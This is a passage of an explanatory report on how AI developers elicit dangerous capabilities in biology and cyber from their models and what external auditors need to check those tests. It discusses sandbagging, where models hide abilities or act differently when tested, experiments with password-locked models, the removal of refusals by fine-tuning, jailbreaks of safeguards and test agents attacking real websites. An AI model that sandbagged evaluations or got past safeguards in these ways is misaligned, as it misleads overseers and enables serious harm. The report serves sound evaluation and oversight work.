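# Giving external auditors access to methods for eliciting dangerous capabilities from AI models

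## What capability elicitation is and who audits it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release to learn whether they could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. Suppose a company reports that its new model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon, and asks an outside specialist to confirm this. She questions the model, and it declines to answer. Because the developer trained the model to decline, this shows only how it responds to plain requests, while the company's claim was about what it is able to do. Someone who found a way around the refusals, or who obtained a copy of the model and trained them out, could use abilities that the specialist never saw.

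In practice, developers tend to frame such claims in terms of what they can rule out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said that rising test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science or engineering background who tried to develop such weapons, and it added protections as a precaution. To check a statement like that, or a more reassuring one, an outsider has to ask how hard the developer tried to make the model perform.

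### Tests, safeguards and elicitation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the usual two-stage process. In the first stage, the developer tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold that requires protective measures. In the second, the developer assesses whether those measures work well enough to go ahead. If the first test underestimates the model's capabilities, the developer may never reach the second stage.

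SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an example of such a test in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what models can do in the life sciences, gave OpenAI's model four sets of difficult questions and compared its scores with those of PhD-level experts. SecureBio then set longer tasks in which the model had to plan, write code and use computational biology tools, and its scientists questioned the model by hand. On one question set, which tested knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship.

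Safeguards are measures that stop users from obtaining harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block hazardous queries or answers. They can remove these two kinds of safeguard separately. For SecureBio's tests, OpenAI switched off its biological filters and also supplied a variant of the model without the trained refusals. Such a variant is usually called a helpful-only model, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as one that the developer has trained further to answer any request, even a harmful one.

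The refusals greatly affected what SecureBio could measure. On one of the longer tasks, the version OpenAI meant to release refused outright, while the helpful-only variant set the highest score SecureBio had recorded. On another, a protein-design exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat every other model on everything it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps, so its ability to do them went unmeasured.

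Capability elicitation means getting a model to do a task as well as it can, so that a test does not underestimate it. Removing refusals is one part of this. The simplest technique is better prompting, in which the tester words the task so that the model thinks strategically or breaks the problem into parts. Other techniques give the model extra resources. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists tools, such as a command line or internet access, and scaffolds, which are software that lets a model act in steps and revise its work. Testers can also have the model produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another.

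Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen data or tasks. A tester can use it to remove refusals, improve the model's skill in a particular field, or both. It costs far more than writing a better prompt and requires expertise that few organisations outside the large developers have.

AISI cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. That range is for general performance and may not hold for planning laboratory work or attacking a network. AISI also calls elicitation part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model and get different results.

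The elicitation method is the whole procedure a tester used: the prompts, the tools, any further training and its data, and the test settings. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability the test showed and what better elicitation would have shown. A test result alone doesn't reveal this gap, which becomes apparent when someone else elicits more capability from the same model.

How much elicitation is enough depends on which malicious actors the developer is worried about. AISI points out that they differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power. A test meant to cover an amateur with a chat account can reasonably leave out expensive fine-tuning. Leaving it out would be hard to defend for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, since a well-funded group could do the fine-tuning itself.

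### What a developer can share

A developer that invites an outsider to check its tests can share a model with fewer safeguards, the elicitation method, or the evidence the method produced. Each carries a different kind of risk, though people often call all three "access".

The model with fewer safeguards is the most directly dangerous, because anyone who can query it can get harmful help just by asking, without any skill at elicitation. But the developer can keep the model on its own servers, record every query and end access on an agreed day. OpenAI says it gives assessors models intended for the public by default, and provides helpful-only models under strict security measures when the evaluation requires them.

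A developer cannot take back an elicitation method once someone has learned it. A person who has learned how to draw a dangerous ability out of one model might try the same method on another, including one with public weights, where no developer could stop them. AISI's remark about poor transfer eases this worry somewhat, since a leaked method is less useful if it works badly on other models. But that may not be true of every method, and a general approach to fine-tuning is likely to stay useful longer than a prompt tailored to one model's behavior.

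The evidence ranges from harmless to very sensitive. A percentage score gives an attacker little help, but a transcript of a successful run may contain the full dangerous answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters off, occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its replies. Such replies pose an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. SecureBio commits in its principles for model assessment to withhold such material from its public reports and to say whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

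Developers share different combinations of these items. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave SecureBio the helpful-only variant and some suggestions for eliciting the model's maximum capabilities, but SecureBio chose the methods and generated its own evidence. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it showed outside reviewers its fine-tuning method and the resulting evidence but did not ask them to repeat the training.

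### Who the auditors are

An external auditor is any person or organisation outside the developer that checks the developer's safety claims. An evaluator runs tests and a reviewer examines methods and evidence, though the same organisation may do both.

Much of the best-known work comes from small research organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, studies how far models can carry out long tasks and AI research on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio covers biology. Commercial firms also do this work, such as Irregular, which tests models on offensive cybersecurity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

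Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK's AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, and OpenAI works with both. These institutes have an advantage where the relevant knowledge is classified. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that in such areas a developer may lack the data or expertise to test its own model properly, and private evaluators will often lack them too.

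In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Fewer combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a dangerous subject and enough security to protect what they learn.

### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

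In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own work. In the Forum's biology example, a developer asks experts which steps in making a weapon are hardest, then tests its model on laboratory-protocol questions meant to represent those steps. The outsider examines whether the questions do represent those steps and are set at the right difficulty. The outsider can also rerun the tests, but may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that this is often hard to arrange.

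A confirmatory review can find a developer's argument inadequate. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's reviewers, who had also seen non-public material, judged in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Their finding was about the argument, so the risk could still have been low.

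Robustness means testing a safety claim with methods that the assessor chooses and that differ from the developer's. Examples include SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol and adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to get past the safeguards as a malicious user would. Agreement between independent teams using different methods supports the claim. If one team elicits markedly more capability than the developer did, the developer learns that its own elicitation missed some of what the model can do.

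Supplementation mainly provides expertise or labor that the developer lacks, rather than checking a claim. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists use a helpful-only model to work through biological scenarios that the specialists devised. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice.

Each function requires different things from the developer. A reviewer confirming a result needs the method and the evidence, and may never use the model. An evaluator working on robustness needs the model, perhaps with limited safety training, and can in principle work without the developer's method. But if that evaluator finds less than the developer did, or nothing, it is hard to tell without the developer's method whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluator's elicitation was weak.

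The Forum's categories are useful, but its members are the companies being assessed. It leaves the timing and depth of outside assessments largely to the developer, and recommends that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary". Much of the current disagreement between developers and auditors is over who decides what is necessary.

### From GPT-4 to the autumn of 2026

OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4, in 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested that model and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of that year. By 2024, people who tracked the companies' practices complained that METR appeared to have had no special access since, and that other evaluators had little. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI arranged a broader set of outside assessments, which included laboratory planning and offensive hacking. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded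 Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, but according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

Demand for independent evaluators rose sharply in 2026, after AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. In September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators called for standards of their own. Nearly 30 countries backed a statement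 in favour of independent evaluations. The heads of the large American developers signed a voluntary White House accord pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to admit embedded evaluators, external auditors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that OpenAI's version fell well short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the program's first assignments concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch them if they did not, and so have little to do with biological weapons.

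## Why auditors need to know how capabilities were elicited

Internal and external auditors mostly have to check claims that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as give serious help with a weapon or break into a well-defended network. Developers support these claims with tests that the model failed. How strongly a failed test supports the claim depends on how the testers tried to make the model succeed, which the score alone doesn't show.

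### What a failed test shows

Suppose a tester asks a model to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, even if the prompt was clumsy, as long as the tester scored the attempt correctly and did not supply the answer. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have run the test badly, perhaps by stopping too early or leaving the model's trained refusals in place.

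Eliciting a dangerous capability from a model proves that the capability exists, but a failed attempt shows only that one method did not bring it out. A claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability relies on failed attempts. The claim is only as strong as the elicitation methods used, so an auditor who does not know those methods cannot judge it.

Auditors have less need to know how hard a developer tried to elicit dangerous capabilities if the developer concedes that its model could be dangerous and relies on safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. They then have more need to know whether the safeguards work.

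*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people put the request in an unusual format. Nobody noticed this until after the system was released.

### How much elicitation can add

AISI does not name the research behind its figure of 5 to 20 times more training compute, but the same range appears in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which based it on a review of earlier experiments.

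The compute-equivalent gain expresses the benefit of a technique, such as access to a search engine, as a multiple of the computing power used in training. Researchers apply the technique to a model trained with a known amount of computing power and note the new score. They then estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique, and divide that by the original amount. For instance, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine scored higher on tests of facts and mathematics than a model trained with about 20 times as much computing power, so its gain was more than 20.

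AISI's range simplifies these results. Most of the techniques gave gains equivalent to using more than 5 times the compute, and some gave gains equivalent to more than 20 times, so 20 is not an upper limit. Each figure applies to only one technique on particular tests. Training a model on human instructions was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and place little confidence in any single estimate. There is also no way to convert a multiple of compute directly into points on a test of weapons knowledge, which is the form in which a developer would set a threshold.

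Developers were already building such techniques into their products in 2023, so an auditor today needs to know how much capability remains to be found after the developer's own work. METR (2024) tried to measure this for GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming and web research. OpenAI's further training had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, to about 30%. METR's engineers then improved the prompts, added tools and had a second model pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. METR took the result as tentative evidence that further elicitation would not add a great deal to a competently trained model's performance, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

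Later work on hacking is less reassuring. It mainly varies the token budget, which limits how much text a model may process during an attempt, measured in word fragments called tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which many criminals could afford.

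UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how a larger token budget changes a model's time horizon, defined here as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget may miss more capability with each generation.

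The effect varies a great deal between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five public tests, with these average gains:

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
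| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual token budgets were already fairly high. UK AISI puts the improvement on those tests at about 25% when it is measured from 1 million tokens instead. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on how much elicitation the developer had already done.

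A model that runs out of budget on a task might not have done better with a larger one. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit in about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely improved its results. To find out whether the budget is limiting a model's score, testers have to raise it and check whether the score improves.

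The method can also overstate a model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the model learned after each attempt whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. A hacker gets that kind of feedback by seeing whether a break-in works, but someone planning laboratory work would wait much longer for it. None of these studies measured the gap for weapons-related biology, and UK AISI suspects that larger budgets help less where feedback is slow or absent. Better prompts from specialists, or fine-tuning, could matter more there.

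### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger protection if it scores 60% or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. The developer reports a score of 48%, but did not try another elicitation method that would have added 15 points. With it, the model would have scored 63%, and the developer would have had to add the protection.

Now suppose the developer did try the method, and the 48% already includes its effect. The 12-point margin is much more reassuring. The published score is the same in both cases, so an auditor can tell which case applies only from the record of what the developer tried.

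A larger test would not help. If the 48% comes from 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 52%. With 5,000 questions, it narrows to about 47% to 49%. The result then looks very reliable, but someone who knows the other method can still get the model to score 63%.

Developers can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer" for this purpose, and METR suggests a similar margin for gains that later work might unlock. An 8-point buffer, the size of METR's improvement on GPT-4, would leave this model below the threshold at 56%, but a 15-point buffer would not. Nobody can choose sensibly between them without knowing which methods produced the 48%, since a developer that has tried every inexpensive method needs a smaller buffer than one that only wrote a better prompt.

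### Statistical doubt and elicitation doubt

The example involves both statistical doubt, which comes from running too few attempts, and elicitation doubt, which comes from running the wrong kind of attempt. The two are easy to confuse.

The statistical kind can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model fails a task 20 times out of 20. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate under that method is p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. So at 95% confidence, 20 straight failures still allow a true success rate of about 14%. At that rate, an attacker who could recognise a success would have a slightly better than even chance of getting one in five attempts. More failures in a row lower this limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 520 bring it down to 0.57%.

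These figures all describe the success rate under the method the tester used. If the tester asks only plain questions and the model always refuses them, even a million attempts will show only that the model refuses plain questions.

Kaur's analysis shows how the two doubts interact. In it, *a* is the chance that a procedure brings out a harmful result if the model is dangerous, and *b* is the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. Each independent failure to bring out a harmful result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*). If *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, one failure cuts the odds to a ninth of what they were. If *a* is 1% and *b* is 0.5%, the same reduction takes more than 400 failures. If *a* and *b* are equal, the factor is 1, so failures don't change the odds.

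An expert who asks a hundred questions, each building on the last answer, has made one attempt in Kaur's sense. A report that counts each question as a separate attempt greatly overstates the evidence.

To estimate *a*, testers need a positive control, which is a model they know has the ability. If their procedure elicits the ability from the control, a failure on the new model is some evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Auditors can reasonably ask for these success rates, even though Kaur's percentages are only illustrative and *b* is hard to estimate in practice. The rates can mislead, for example if the new model behaves differently when it detects a test, because the control would then make the procedure look more effective than it is.

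### Human attackers and hidden abilities

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of risk that a developer may want elicitation to rule out. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that testing did not. The two kinds of elicitation use overlapping techniques, but showing that each worked requires quite different arguments.

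For human attackers, whether elicitation bounds the risk depends mostly on whether the testers have more labour and skill than the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. The comparison can become outdated because researchers keep publishing better methods. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test when they do. A developer that has released the weights can't take them back, and Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the whole research community.

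An auditor who wants to check such a comparison needs to know how many people worked on the elicitation, what expertise they had, how long they spent and how much computing power they used. Public documents seldom include these details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a fairly high mark of 75% for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers, but could not find what resources the developer assumed those attackers had or how much computing power was used for fine-tuning.

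Hidden ability is harder to rule out. The main concern is sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during a test. Redwood Research argues that prompting a helpful-only model is enough if whatever holds the model back would also have appeared during its helpfulness training and been removed. A general reluctance to discuss dangerous subjects would probably have appeared during that training, but sandbagging aimed at a few important tests might not have.

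If a model may be holding back on a dangerous task, a developer can fine-tune it on that task. This works if the model also underperforms on the training examples and the training penalises it for doing so. The first condition can fail when there are only a handful of suitable tasks and the training leaves out the one that matters. The second can fail when the model is better at the task than the people grading it, who then cannot tell a held-back answer from a good one.

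Redwood Research thought that models at the time of writing were not capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting would be enough to elicit their capabilities. That assumption has become harder to rely on. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that leading models can behave differently during evaluations and can imitate weaker systems. The researchers think many of the prerequisites for sandbagging are already in place.

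### Experiments on models that hide abilities

Testers never learn an ordinary model's true level of ability, so they cannot tell how close their results came to it. Researchers get around this by building models with abilities they have hidden themselves. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reveal certain abilities only in response to a password. The researchers used the password to see what a model could do, then checked how much of that ability other methods recovered without it. They used both a standard password-locked model and a new design that resists elicitation more strongly.

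Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, activation steering (which adjusts the signals inside a model as it runs) and fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a task that required writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it from the more resistant kind. Combinations of techniques seemed to do better than single ones. They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

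A developer that had relied on prompting would have been right about the multiple-choice questions but wrong about the code, and could not have discovered the error from its own results. A method's success on one format is therefore weak evidence that it works on another. This matters for biology, where testers often combine question sets with longer practical tasks.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) also found that fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations often recovered abilities that models had been trained to hide. When testers had no demonstrations and could only grade the models' answers, training still often worked, but less reliably.

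Taylor and colleagues ran a contest that came closer to an audit. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed abilities, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team judged one of the five models correctly when it was not allowed to train them, and two when it was. Yet training on the test task itself recovered full performance from both concealing models. It sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove concealment. That is a minor drawback for someone who wants to know what a model can do, since the higher score is the relevant one in either case.

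Neither training the models not to refuse nor training them on tasks where they had concealed nothing recovered the hidden abilities. An auditor who hears only that a developer "used a helpful-only model" or "fine-tuned the model" therefore lacks the detail that decided the outcome in these experiments. The evidence is limited because all of these researchers planted the weakness themselves, and Taylor and colleagues warn that planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises on its own.

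### Whether auditors could rely on their own methods

If a developer's elicitation might be weak, there is a good case for letting auditors ignore it and run their own. An auditor who works separately doesn't inherit the developer's mistakes and has no commercial interest in a low score. If the auditor elicits a dangerous capability, the developer's method hardly matters. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that government evaluators can use national security information in their tests. Practical guidance is also improving. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, has published advice for third-party evaluators that includes how to run elicitation experiments.

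An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret because outsiders usually have less to work with than the developer. In its GPT-4 study, METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which offered one type of training, and it thought full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results. In separate guidelines, METR (2024) supplied some basic software for running models as agents and said it expected developers to have significantly better versions. An auditor with weaker tools and a few days will often find less than the developer did, so the audit adds very little to the developer's own findings.

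An equally skilled auditor who used only its own method would still leave the developer's procedure unchecked. Suppose that in the invented example the auditor's method produces a score of 45%, so both results are below the 60% threshold. The model may lack the ability, or neither team may have tried the method that adds 15 points. If the auditor gets 63% instead, nobody learns why the developer's test fell short or whether the same fault affects its other tests. Developers reuse their procedures on later models that the auditor may never see, so the procedure needs checking as well as the score.

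An auditor who starts from the developer's elicitation method may miss the same capabilities the developer missed. Running independent tests before reading the method would avoid most of this problem, but it takes more time, which auditors are already short of.

UK AISI's protocol for its own elicitation experiments shows roughly what a record of elicitation can contain. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They check that test material has not leaked into the data used to improve the model, fix obvious failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also write up what did not work, to avoid duplicated effort. For an auditor, this may be the most valuable part of the record, because a list of methods that brought no gain shows how far the search went. AISI now also reports results at several token budgets, so that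 readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

Outsiders rarely get this much information in the areas that worry them most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and others report chemical and biological results in varying detail or withhold them as too sensitive. These gaps in reporting, along with tests that examine single tools in isolation, make it unclear whether the evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. The *Singapore Consensus* sees some research on dangerous capability assessment as an area of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could also be sensitive to share.

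## How sharing elicitation methods could lead to misuse

An auditor wants to see which elicitation methods a developer tried, including those that did not improve the model's performance. Someone planning to misuse a model would want the same record, since it would save them from repeating the failures. This overlap is the main safety argument for sharing less. The strength of that argument depends on what the record contains and who could use it.

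### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) counts the potential spread of true information as a hazard if that information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A file of dangerous training examples on a developer's server is therefore a hazard even before anyone copies it. Because the concept covers only true information, the hazard also grows with the quality of the elicitation. Someone who stole an ineffective method would learn little beyond what to avoid.

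Bostrom describes several forms of information that can be dangerous, and three of them apply to elicitation:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Answers that experts wrote to train a model in weapons-related biology could be one.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Merely showing that something is possible can help others to achieve it, so news that a certain kind of training drew out a dangerous ability could be useful even without the training data.
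- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search among them. A developer's list of the tasks on which its model gave the most help would shorten that search.

Secrecy can itself create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

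### What an elicitation package contains

A developer that shares its elicitation work with an auditor could provide anything from a description of its approach to the altered model itself. Some of these would help an attacker much more than others.

General techniques, such as fine-tuning a model to stop refusing, help a malicious user least, because researchers have published papers on them and the user still has to apply them to a particular model and subject.

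Data and tasks from a dangerous field are especially useful to an attacker, because they replace specialists the attacker would otherwise have to recruit. In the experiments on password-locked models, a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a hidden ability. A short file of demonstrations could therefore give an attacker much of a method's benefit.

Harmful outputs rank higher still. A person can use a correct answer without having a model or understanding how the tester obtained it. However, each output covers only the question the tester asked.

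Someone who knows of a weakness in a public model's safeguards can exploit it to ask the model as many questions as they like. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters would learn about harmful capabilities, ways around the safeguards and flaws in the filters. This information could help adversaries if it leaked, but it may not stay useful for long, because a developer that learns of the leak can try to repair the filters on a model it hosts.

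The altered model is the most dangerous thing to share because it needs no further elicitation. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack.

This order is a rule of thumb with exceptions. One complete answer about a pathogen could do more damage than a method for bypassing the filters of a model that knows little biology. Expert demonstrations may also remain useful for longer than a flaw that the developer fixes within a day.

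### The RUSI taskforce's risk categories

The fullest public attempt to list what could go wrong when outsiders test closed models is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The paper draws on 39 experts, consulted mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. They included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of leading AI developers, and some also reviewed drafts. Google, one of the companies whose models outsiders would be testing, supported the project, although the paper does not necessarily represent its views.

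The taskforce settled on seven categories of security risk:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model, by taking its weights or by training a replica on its answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by removing its safety controls |
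| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out through an error or poor protection |
| Credential compromise | Someone obtains an outside tester's login and uses it |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it |

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation separately, as an outcome that can follow from these risks. Weaponisation means using a model's capabilities to do real-world harm, whether or not the user gained access legitimately.

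They also rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Overall, they considered the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous and evaluation data and results among the least, which agrees with both ends of the ranking above. They gave evaluation data and results a low rating for weaponisation but a high one for accidental exposure, because a leak could reveal sensitive findings and methods. Such material may therefore be quite likely to leak, but would do less damage than other things an auditor might hold.

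These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Their scale sorts access by what an outsider can do with a model and does not distinguish ordinary models from helpful-only ones. Asking a model questions is therefore rated among the lower-risk types of access, even if the model is helpful-only.

The taskforce had little direct evidence. Hurel and colleagues state that "some of the threats are hypothetical" and that companies disclose few incidents. Many of their examples do not involve auditing. For access persistence, they describe an Anthropic contractor that left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning, with no evidence that anyone misused it. Several of the categories also concern commercial loss as much as public danger. For example, a competitor that reconstructs a training method harms the developer but may not endanger anyone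 else.

### What attackers already have

An attacker can do a lot without any leak, as one of the taskforce's examples shows. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023, ran on GPT-J 6B, a model with public weights. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned the model on specialised data, much of it about malware. If the claim is true, he didn't need a stolen model or a developer's confidential method.

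A leak adds harm to the extent that it lets attackers do things they could not have done otherwise. For a fine-tuning method, this depends mainly on whether they have access to the model's weights. Someone who can only send questions to a closed model cannot train it, so the method is of little use to them. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, outsiders can try the method in a limited way, but the developer can inspect the data they submit. Once the weights have been published or stolen, an attacker who has them and enough computing power can use the method directly. This could happen long after the leak if another developer releases the weights of an equally capable model on which the method also works.

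Leaking a method that has already been published adds very little to the risk of misuse. Hurel and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Simon Lermen and others used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, so it is already publicly known that this can be done. A leaked record could still pose some attention hazard by revealing which of many published methods a leading developer had found to work best.

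The usefulness of a leak also depends on what the attacker lacks. A state weapons programme with its own scientists would learn little from tasks written by a developer's biologists. A lone amateur might learn more but lack the computing power to train a large model. The leak would probably be most useful to a group that has model weights and hardware but few experts.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta tried to give only researchers access to a powerful language model. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the model in four sizes under a noncommercial research licence. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply, and Meta would decide case by case. It wanted more people to study how such models work and how to reduce problems such as bias and misinformation.

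Approved applicants could download the weights. Within days, the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network where anyone could copy it. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link first appeared on the message board 4chan and spread quickly. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

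Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended the process as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA in the worst possible position, because most of the public still could not easily use it, while it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

In a letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that this was not simply an accident, because Meta should have known the model would spread given how little protection it had built into the release. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on its own systems instead. But they accepted that having the full model makes some research possible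 that closed systems do not readily allow.

The known damage was modest. By June, according to the senators, people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Stanford researchers had also taken down a chatbot they built from LLaMA after it gave false and troubling answers. A CyberScoop article said it was quite possible to produce spam or disinformation with the model, but that fine-tuning it for other harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill.

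Hurel and colleagues use LLaMA as their example of accidental exposure and describe the recipients as doing safety and security work. Meta's announcement describes a much broader research programme, so this was not a failed audit. It also involved weights, which anyone can use as they are, while an elicitation method needs a model. The case is still relevant to auditors because Meta checked only the people who received the first copies. Any one of them could then share the files with the whole world, and the licence could not stop them.

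### Weighing a leak against a missed danger

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the number of people with access affects the decision to share a method.

Suppose that a developer wrongly clears 5% of its models. Its tests miss a dangerous capability, and it releases the model with too little protection. An outside auditor who has not seen the developer's elicitation method catches 40% of these errors before release, while one who has seen it catches 70%. If *H* is the expected harm from releasing a wrongly cleared model, sharing the method prevents on average

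0.05 × (0.70 − 0.40) × *H* = 0.015*H*

for each model, or 1.5% of the harm at stake.

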